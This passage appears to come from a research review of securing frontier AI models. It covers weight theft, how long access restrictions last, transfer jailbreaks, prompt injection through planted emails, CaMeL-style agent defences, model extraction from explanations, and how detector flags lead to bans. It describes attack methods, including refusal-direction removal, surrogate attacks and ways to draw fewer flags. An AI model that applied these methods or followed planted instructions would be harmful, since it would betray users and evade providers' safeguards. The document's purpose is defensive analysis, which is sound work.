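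A thief would also have white-box access and could compute the gradients that most attackers in the earlier sections had to estimate. The thief could look for a direction in the activations linked to refusal, as Shah and colleagues did, and subtract it. After that, the thief would have little need to jailbreak the stolen copy, but could use it as an exact surrogate for developing attacks on the provider's own service.

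Weight theft would also remove the distinction between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable's classifiers are separate systems, so a thief could run the underlying model without them. This makes weight theft much worse than a stolen account or a distillation campaign, which produces only an imitation of the model. The thief would still need to pay for enough computing power to run it.

### How long a restriction buys time

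Even if nobody steals the weights, restricting access to a model loses most of its value once an open-weight model is equally capable. UK AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well as recent open ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

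If the same lag applied to Claude Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have caught up between early August and early November 2026, though this is a rough estimate. UK AISI cautions that its measurement can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The institute also didn't try to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may have been slightly shorter. The result covers only cybersecurity and doesn't show how long a restriction on biological knowledge would last.

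A test in July suggests that the April jump was hard to match quickly. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared leading US models with Kimi K3, which Moonshot was about to release with open weights. The most capable US models took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of 41 exploit tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the best US models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17.

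But averages can hide what a persistent attacker could achieve. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the two best closed models. At a one-in-ten success rate, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, though, and defenders of a real network might have noticed the first few attempts.

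Distillation may also shorten the lag. Anthropic says that recent progress by the companies it accused depends in significant part on abilities extracted from American models. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion and uses it to argue for limits on chip exports, and it doesn't estimate how much slower these companies would have been without Claude. If the claim is right, bans and verification delay the release of similar models that anyone can download, as well as stopping individual attackers.

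A head start can also end early if a competitor releases a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards, which a developer cannot prevent by restricting its own model. For planning, it is better to treat the four to seven months as time for defenders to fix the flaws they find with a restricted model than to assume that attackers have nothing during that period.

### The burden on honest researchers and small firms

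Identity-based restrictions favour people who can prove they are trustworthy, which is easier for large companies. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) objects that approved-user programmes protect companies that can afford the contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on have no such budgets. Attackers may then have powerful tools before independent maintainers have equivalent ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) raises the related concern that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

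The terms support part of this objection. An independent researcher can apply for Daybreak Blue but normally not for Red, and Blue doesn't change the safeguards on OpenAI's two newest general models. Anthropic lets organisations on its API and Enterprise plans apply for any tier, but its help page lists only the Defense Access tier for smaller plans. OpenAI's terms also require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the rules, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A bank could accept that risk more easily than a three-person firm.

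The companies reply partly that most defensive work needs no special approval. Anthropic says unverified users can use its generally available models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. It has also offered funding to address the gap that O'Shei describes. Project Glasswing began with $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and in August Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that repair open-source software.

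A stronger argument for verification is that it lets a provider relax its safeguards for some people. Without it, the provider would have to apply the same safeguards to everyone, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders already complain of high refusal rates. A penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems) sends much the same requests as a criminal, and an identity check gives the provider information that the requests don't contain.

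This justifies having a programme, but not every rule for who gets in. Funding doesn't help a skilled researcher who works alone and can't apply for the top tier. Providers could admit such people based on their record, such as vulnerabilities they have responsibly reported, and monitor their accounts more closely in return. Providers would then have to review more applications, and attackers would have more accounts to steal.

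## What can attackers do without an account or without querying the model?

Two kinds of attack largely avoid account checks and query limits, which restrict people who send their own queries. A transfer attack may need only one query to the target, and prompt injection reaches the model through an honest user, so the attacker needs no account.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

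A transfer attack works when the surrogate and the target share weaknesses, such as the fragile features that image classifiers trained on similar data tend to have in common. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found a similar pattern for jailbreaks. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and measured how alike each pair of models was. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they looked up the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, then calculated

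similarity = (neighbour pairs that both models have) / (neighbour pairs that at least one model has).

Each model has a million such pairs. If two models share half of theirs, the similarity is 500,000 / 1,500,000, or 0.33. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, and it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones too.

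### Where the surrogate comes from

An attacker can download an open-weight model without sending any queries, or query a target model and train a surrogate on its outputs. Papernot and colleagues used the second method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). They queried the target for labels on some inputs, trained a surrogate on those labels, used the surrogate's gradients to generate more inputs, and repeated the process. After 800 queries, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples made with the surrogates, and one hosted by Google misclassified 89%.

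The surrogate doesn't have to be an exact copy of the target or even the same kind of model. One surrogate gave the same label as its target for only 89% of inputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as surrogates for every type of classifier studied except decision trees.

The attacker makes the 800 queries only once and can then build any number of examples offline. The label-only attack by Liu and colleagues takes about 180 queries per photograph, so a surrogate that took 800 queries to build would require fewer queries in total from the fifth photograph on. A surrogate for a large modern model would probably take more queries to build.

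Angell and colleagues showed that training on a model's answers also helps attackers when the target is a language model. They trained three open-weight models to imitate the answers that a model from another developer gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. After this training, jailbreaks developed on the three models transferred better to the models they imitated. Because the instructions were harmless, a classifier for harmful requests should not flag them. Even the smallest of the copying campaigns against Claude collected nearly three times as many exchanges. The experiment used models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the gain may differ for the largest closed models.

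Once the attack is ready, a stateful detector has little evidence of it, because the detector relies on patterns across queries and the attacker sends only one. A probe or classifier that evaluates each input separately can still detect the attack.

### Transfer to recent closed models

Altered images now transfer well. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, changed photographs so that closed models would describe a different picture. For each photograph, they chose an unrelated target image and minimised

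the sum, over all surrogates, of the distance between the features of the altered photograph and the features of the target image,

while changing each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps out of 255. The features are activations from five open models that process images, including three versions of CLIP. Each closed model then described both the altered photograph and the target image, and a language model scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates from August 2026, with 1,000 pairs of images per model.

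| Target model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The attack had been tuned on six earlier commercial models but not on these five, so the August results come closer to an attack without any queries. Cleaning up the image before the model processed it gave limited protection. On the six earlier models, JPEG compression lowered the success rate from 86% to 80%. The most effective of six such defences, which uses a trained network to remove the attacker's changes, lowered it to 59%.

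A score of 0.5 means only that the two descriptions seem to share a main subject, so a successful attacker may not control the details. The average score across the five models was 0.54. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a similar threshold in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, with only three versions of CLIP as surrogates. Their attack also outperformed earlier ones on every closed model they tested.

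Getting a model to misdescribe a picture is also different from getting it to give forbidden help. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes jailbreaks that combine images and text and were developed on open models. These jailbreaks succeeded about 8% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 but about 44% of the time on Opus 4.7, so a newer version is not always harder to attack.

Text-only jailbreaks have transferred less reliably. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the best attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 19% on GPT-5. Almost every earlier method failed completely on GPT-5.

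The best evidence on whether prompt injections transfer between models comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten an open-weight Qwen model and transferred to no closed model. These 95 are only a subset, so their zero transfer rate does not describe Qwen attacks in general.

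A better guide is a set of 2,679 successful attacks that the organisers reran on every model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25–64% on more vulnerable models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model.

An attacker therefore gains most from a surrogate that is at least as hard to attack as the target. Open-weight models were generally among the easier models to attack, which makes them poor surrogates for the most robust closed models. But participants submitted these attacks through a web interface, and the results may not hold for attacks that a program has optimised to transfer between models.

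### Instructions planted in what a model reads

In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. An attacker has sent an email with instructions that make the assistant mark another email, about a contract deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. The user has a verified account and made a harmless request, so they would pass every check in the previous section, and banning their account would only punish the victim.

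Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less, but they can send the same email to many people. An email that worked on 0.5% of assistants would succeed about 50 times if 10,000 of them read it.

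Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which an automated attacker targeting Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A provider can't cap these attempts by account, because each one arrives inside content that an honest user asked the model to read.

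### Limiting what the model may do

Access control can still help if it applies to the model instead of the user. The principle of least privilege, used in computer security since the 1970s, is to give each part of a system only the permissions it needs. An assistant that summarises email doesn't need permission to send, delete or mark messages. If the assistant in the example lacked these permissions, the attacker could not make it mark the deadline email as read, although the summary might still omit that email. Unlike a detector such as TaskTracker, this limit works even if the attack goes undetected.

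Fixed permissions don't suit an assistant that sometimes has to send email. Progent, a system for controlling agents, uses a language model to write rules for each task and a conventional program to check every tool call against them. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open-weight model, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, but it used only one handwritten template, so a stronger attacker might still succeed.

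### How CaMeL checks each action

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, goes further by setting the plan before the system opens any outside text. It uses two language models and a conventional program called an interpreter. One of the models, called the privileged model, receives only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.

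The interpreter runs the plan and stores what each tool returns, without showing it to the privileged model. If a step involves reading outside text, a quarantined model reads it and returns a value in the format the plan specifies. The quarantined model has no tools, so instructions hidden in the text can at most make it return a wrong value.

The interpreter also labels each value with its source and permitted readers. Anything calculated from an untrusted value is untrusted too. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

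Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The plan for this request has three steps.

| Step | Label on the data | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Get the last email | The email is untrusted. | Always allowed |
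| Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address | The address is untrusted, because it comes from the email. | No tool call to check |
| Send the reminder to that address | The text comes from the user's request and is trusted, but the address is not. | Allowed if the user already trusts the address; otherwise the system asks |

Suppose an attacker wrote the last email and included an instruction to forward the whole inbox and a false address for Bob. The instruction has no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the privileged model never reads the email. The false address reaches the third step, where the policy flags it as unfamiliar and prompts the user. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, but his design had no labels or policy, so it would have sent the reminder to the attacker.

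### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks involving email, banking, travel and the workplace chat service Slack. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

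Later tests found a much higher cost. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two newer models. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a rival design on all 97 tasks.

| Test | Tasks completed for comparison | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Successful attacks on CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, under attack | 84% (no defence) | 77% | None within its threat model |
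| Garby and colleagues, no attack | 67–71% (CaMeL without policies) | 37.5% | None |
| *SecureClaw*, no attack | 61% (SecureClaw) | 30% | 0 of 629 |

The policies seem to account for many of the tasks that CaMeL fails to complete. When Garby and colleagues switched them off, CaMeL completed nearly twice as many tasks, and only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. Setting the plan in advance had already stopped most attacks, since about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations required an action that the plan would never contain. But these attacks didn't adapt to the defense, and an attacker who knew the policies were off could concentrate on the remaining third.

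CaMeL reduces task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) used CaMeL without policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On one benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

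They also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. One agent may copy text from a web page into its instructions to another agent, whose privileged model treats the text as a user's request. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. None succeeded once the agents passed instructions and outside data through separate channels. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark's attacks may have been too weak to test the strongest models.

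Simpler controls don't necessarily protect as well. In *INFUSE* (2026), a CaMeL-style control that checked only operating-system commands barely changed the attack success rate. In the same test, an adapted version of Progent reduced the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because the plan has to anticipate pop-ups and page layouts that the privileged model can't see. The plans in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had about 40 branches for such situations, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without protection, the paper's system completed 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt.

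### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL controls what an agent does, so it doesn't protect against text that is false. If an email gives the wrong date for a meeting, the agent's summary of the email will repeat that date.

An attacker can also influence which branch of a plan the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues put fake cookie pop-ups in advertisements. Their agent's plan included a step for closing such pop-ups, so the agent clicked on them and went to the attacker's site. In another attack, they altered an advertisement's pixels until the vision model returned the wrong place to click, in effect planting an adversarial example on a web page. A second vision model that checked the first did not stop this attack, even at a setting that caused many false alarms.

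Policies are less useful here because a click could do anything from closing a window to deleting a file, depending on what is on the screen. Progent doesn't cover such actions, according to *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026).

Labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice. If a plan sends a message only when an account balance exceeds a certain amount, the message reveals something about the balance without containing it. CaMeL blocks the simplest version of this leak, but Garby and colleagues constructed a program that leaks a yes-or-no answer that the labels don't capture. CaMeL also restarts failed plans outside the part that tracks labels, so an attacker could in principle collect many such answers, and twenty would be enough to find a balance of up to a million.

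Stricter labelling can block more and more harmless actions, because everything an agent does after reading sensitive data counts as sensitive unless something can remove the label. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this on more than 9,000 artificial tasks. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because no agent in between had to handle the data. But connecting every pair of agents takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20, and someone has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped, but no arrangement prevented the problem entirely, so a practical system needs a safe way to remove labels.

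One way is to let the plan mark particular untrusted data as acceptable before the agent has read any of it, as in the system that Garby and colleagues built. The system completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both of those, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't block such an attack without also blocking the legitimate payment.

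The other way is to ask the user to approve certain actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a permission system lowered the share of completed AgentDojo tasks by only 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person who gave these approvals. Real users may be less careful than the simulated one. Willison points out that people who have to approve too many actions can start approving everything, including the unfamiliar address in the email example.

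## Do interpretability and access control help or hinder each other?

Interpretability reveals how a model works, and access control often depends on withholding that information, so the two conflict when a provider shows explanations to its users. A bank may have to tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them, and a doctor may want to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. But explanations are an extra output, and attackers can request them just as other customers do.

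### What an explanation gives away

The leak is easiest to calculate for a linear model with d inputs:

score = w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + … + wd × xd + b.

The attacker has to find d weights and the constant b. Each score gives one equation, so d + 1 well-chosen queries are enough. The classifier in the first section has 1,000 inputs, so this takes 1,001 queries. The attacker could send all zeros to get b and then set one input at a time to 1 to get each weight.

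Many explanations of image classifiers are based on the gradient. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, point out that a linear model's gradient is its list of weights. For a linear model with 1,000 weights, one explanation therefore reveals all of them, and the score that comes with it reveals the constant term b. Converting the score to a probability p doesn't protect the model, because the gradient is then p(1 − p) times the weights and the attacker can divide by that factor. At a score of +2, p is 0.88 and the factor is 0.105, so a gradient value of 0.0105 means a weight of 0.1.

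A network with one hidden layer takes more work. Milli and colleagues study networks of the form

f(x) = sum over h hidden units of w × max(A · x, 0),

where each unit has its own list of weights A and its own output weight w. A unit contributes only when A · x is positive, so the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off. Suppose f = 2 × max(x1, 0) + 3 × max(x2, 0). The gradient is (2, 3) where both inputs are positive and (0, 3) where only x2 is. The difference, (2, 0), is the first unit's contribution. The attacker can move along a random line, find each change in the gradient by binary search, and recover one unit per change. The differences leave the signs uncertain, but another 2h scores settle them.

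An attacker who can see gradients needs on the order of h log h queries to reconstruct a network with h hidden units, however many inputs it has, provided that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others'. An attacker who sees only the model's scores needs on the order of d × h queries, where d is the number of inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, that is about 78,000 scores, compared with about 3,000 gradients if the attacker runs a 30-step binary search for each hidden unit.

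Milli and colleagues trained copies to match a network's outputs, with or without access to its gradients. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 without. For two larger networks, including ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradient over slightly altered images, a common way to make explanations easier to read, gave almost no protection against copying.

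In these results, gradients saved attackers the most queries on the simplest models, so a model that is easy to understand may also be the easiest to copy from its explanations. This complicates NCSC's advice to start with simple, interpretable models where possible, which it gives partly because their behaviour is easier to check.

An attacker can use a copy of the model as a surrogate for transfer attacks, but may not need one. A gradient explanation gives the attacker the full gradient in one query, while measuring it from scores would take hundreds of thousands. In practice, the explanation saves far fewer queries, because recent attacks on image classifiers typically need only a few dozen.

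Other kinds of explanation leak different information. A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with a higher income. This gives the attacker a point just across the decision boundary, which a decision-only attack would otherwise have to search for. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or extract private data. In one study, a copy trained on counterfactuals agreed with the original about 93% of the time after 1,000 queries. In another, attackers recovered decision trees exactly.

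Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that was always unsafe. For example, pixel-by-pixel attributions from two popular methods did not help attackers copy an image classifier. One attack that used gradients still needed 2.5 million queries to produce a copy with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, though a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. Turning explanations off does not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can train a surrogate on the model's outputs and calculate explanations from the surrogate.

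Interpretability leaks much less information if the provider keeps the results private. A probe's score can stay on the provider's servers, so that users learn only whether the system blocked a request. But attackers who have access to a model's internals can use interpretability themselves. *Adversarial Lens* (Dhole, 2025) builds adversarial examples from words that a language model's attention layers predict partway through its computation.

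### Why auditors want to see inside

Withholding information also makes it harder for outside auditors to find weaknesses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to activations, gradients and weights. Many attacks that use only queries slowly estimate what an attacker with gradients could calculate directly. An auditor with internal access can also alter the activations. If the model still behaves safely, this is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search for prompts that cause unsafe behavior, because some failures are easier to trigger this way than with prompts.

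Internal access also lets an auditor test each safeguard separately. If a deployed chatbot refuses a request, an auditor who sees only the refusal may not know whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. An attacker who gets past the filter would then reach a model that nobody had tested without it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives a partial counterargument. It treats query access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, and notes that testing through queries shows how the system would behave in practice and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The benefit of gradients is also less clear for language models, where expert humans still outperformed automated attacks in 2025. Casper and colleagues accept that query-only methods can compete with gradient-based ones on these models, but point out that gradient searches find different attacks, including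 gibberish strings that a person would be unlikely to try.

Cryptographers have long held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a rule Auguste Kerckhoffs published in 1883. Otherwise, the design must stay secret, so few experts can check it for mistakes. Researchers apply the same rule to machine learning when they test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence.

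Kerckhoffs's rule is harder to apply to a model because no part of a model works quite like a key. The owner of a cipher can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing leaked parameters means training a new model. Even then, attacks developed on the old model may transfer to the new one. The rule is a good reason to test a safeguard against people who know how it works, but it doesn't require a provider to give every user gradients. NCSC likewise sees benefits in publishing research, but warns that naming the open-source model behind a product lets attackers know which surrogate to use.

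### Internal access for auditors, plain answers for the public

The obvious compromise is to give different people different amounts of detail. The NCSC suggests this for ordinary systems, where an engineer needs to see more than a customer. A provider can also show customers a chart instead of exact values, which a program could collect.

Casper and colleagues propose three ways to guard against leaks when auditors examine a model. A research interface can run the auditor's analysis on the provider's servers without releasing the weights, although its designers have to make sure that no one can reconstruct the weights from the results. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Finally, contracts and professional rules can make auditors liable for leaks.

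In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access and match them to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | What evaluators can use | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries and outputs, with minimal background information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
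| 2 | Some internals, such as token probabilities and selected activations, with substantial information | A significant increase in ability |
| 3 | Full activations and gradients, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the evaluation |

In January 2026, outside evaluators mostly had the first level of access. Charnock and colleagues note that two of them had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described deeper access as "currently highly limited" and at the developer's discretion.

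Developers have since begun letting some evaluators work inside their companies. In September 2026, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argued that this arrangement allows deeper access under stronger security controls. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four participating organisations and describes a secure on-site environment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publish the limits of their access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

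The access is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One safety researcher said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo Research and Transluce are looking mainly for deception and similar behaviour by the models, so their work may reveal little about attacks by outsiders.

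Restricting internal access to a few people reduces the risk of a leak. The Mythos example assumed that each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 auditors (1 − 0.999^20), compared with 86% with 2,000 people. However, each leak could do more damage, because auditors may learn exactly which attacks work and how the classifiers fail.

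### How flags make bans effective

Interpretability and access control can also strengthen each other. If a detector only blocks requests, an attacker can keep trying until something passes. A provider can stop this by banning accounts, but it first needs evidence of which accounts to ban. Probes and other detectors can supply that evidence by flagging requests.

Suppose an attack takes Q queries, the detector flags a share f of them, and the provider bans an account after k flags. The attack then uses up about

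Q × f / k accounts.

The table uses 660,000 queries, the number that one automated jailbreak search needed. The values of f and k are illustrative and don't describe any actual provider.

| Share of queries flagged (f) | Flags before a ban (k) | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 33,000 |
| 50% | 25 | 13,200 |
| 5% | 10 | 3,300 |
| 0.05% | 10 | 33 |

An attack that needed 33,000 accounts would require more than the roughly 24,000 that all three campaigns to copy Claude used together. One that needed 3,300 would use up about a sixth of the accounts in the largest reseller network Anthropic described. Bans alone might stop the first attack, but they probably wouldn't stop the second if the attacker had access to such a network.

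Identity checks raise the price of each account, and detection raises the number of accounts an attacker needs, so the two effects multiply. If a usable account costs $20, again an illustrative figure, 33,000 accounts cost $660,000, while the queries themselves cost only $330. If verification doubled the price of an account and a better detector doubled the share of queries flagged, the attack would cost four times as much.

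The formula assumes that each ban removes one account. If the provider can link accounts through shared payment details, one ban may remove ten, and the attacker could need up to ten times as many accounts. The formula is of little use for transfer attacks that need only one query, or for prompt injection, where the flags would count against the victim's account.

### How attackers can draw fewer flags

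An attacker who knows about the bans will try to reduce the number of flags, Q × f. Debenedetti and colleagues did this for attacks on image classifiers and reduced flags by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The same reduction in the jailbreak search would cut the 33,000 accounts to between about 4,500 and 22,000. No one has shown that the reduction carries over to language models, but relying on the original figure would be unwise.

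A limit on queries makes this strategy less useful. If an account can make at most c queries before it closes, the attacker needs at least Q / c accounts even if no query is flagged. If c is the copying campaigns' average number of queries per account, the jailbreak search would take the roughly 1,000 accounts already calculated. In the last row of the table, flags alone would use up only 33 accounts, so this limit would matter far more than the bans. Attacks that avoid flags also tend to make more queries in total, which brings them closer to the limit.

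Explanations shown to users could undo some of this protection. If they reduced the necessary queries tenfold, as gradients did when Milli and colleagues copied ResNet-18, the attacker would need only a tenth as many accounts. Oksuz and colleagues also point out that watching for high query volumes becomes less useful as explanations reduce the number of queries an attack requires.

Providers also have to decide when an attacker learns that a query was flagged. Refusing the query immediately reveals the flag, and some attacks need no other feedback. A provider could instead record flags silently and ban accounts later, so that the attacker can't tell which queries caused the ban. But a silent flag lets the answer through, which would be unacceptable for the most dangerous requests.

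### When several layers fail together

Developers often combine safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. The benefit depends on this relation:

share missed by both = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

Two safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks, which is no better than using one safeguard.

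The email contest from the section on probes suggests that such failures overlap. The three defences in the table were tested individually, and 60%, 44% and 32% of teams beat them. If these results had been independent, about 8% of teams would have beaten all three, but 17% beat the combination. The comparison is rough, since skilled teams were probably better at beating every defence. But overlap would arise the same way in practice, because a provider's most capable attackers are likely to be good at beating several safeguards.

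The same change to an attack can also weaken different detectors. Google DeepMind's selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash both missed a far larger share of attacks rewritten as stories than of short attacks. Based on the miss rates in the section on probes, 8.8% of the stories would get past both detectors, compared with 0.7% of the short attacks, even if the detectors' mistakes were independent within each type of attack. An attacker who found this out could evade both more often by sending only stories.

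NCSC recommends diversity as a general design principle, for example by combining models with different architectures or training data. These models should share fewer weaknesses, although an attacker can search for one input that fools all of them.

Bans depend on detection, so they are not a fully separate layer of defense. If the detector misses a certain kind of attack, the accounts behind it stay open. Payment records and coordinated timing are more useful as a second layer because they don't depend on how the attacker words a prompt. An attacker who stole the model's weights would bypass all these layers.

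### False flags and honest specialists

False alarms tend to affect people whose legitimate work resembles what the detector is designed to flag, such as biologists who study dangerous pathogens. Suppose a biologist sends 600 harmless prompts a month and the detector flags 2% of them. The biologist then averages 12 flags a month, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary user in the section on query limits. If the provider bans accounts that receive ten flags in a month, and flags occur independently, the biologist has about a 76% chance of being banned in any given month.

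Raising the limit to 25 flags reduces the biologist's monthly risk to less than 0.1%. But it also lowers the number of accounts the attacker needs from 33,000 to 13,200, if half the attack's queries raise flags. Resetting the count each month also helps patient attackers, who can stop using an account just before it reaches the limit and return to it the next month.

Access control lets a provider set different limits for different accounts, which is better than one limit for everyone. A provider that has verified the biologist's identity and work can allow the biologist's account more flags while keeping a strict limit for new accounts.

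A biologist who loses an account will want to know which prompts or words caused the flags. An attacker would want the same information, and a detailed explanation of a linear probe's flags could reveal much about the directions that raise its score. The provider can show the explanation to its own reviewers instead. NCSC recommends that people examine suspicious behaviour and decide whether it was malicious. A reviewer who finds that it wasn't can restore the account without telling the user what triggered the detector.
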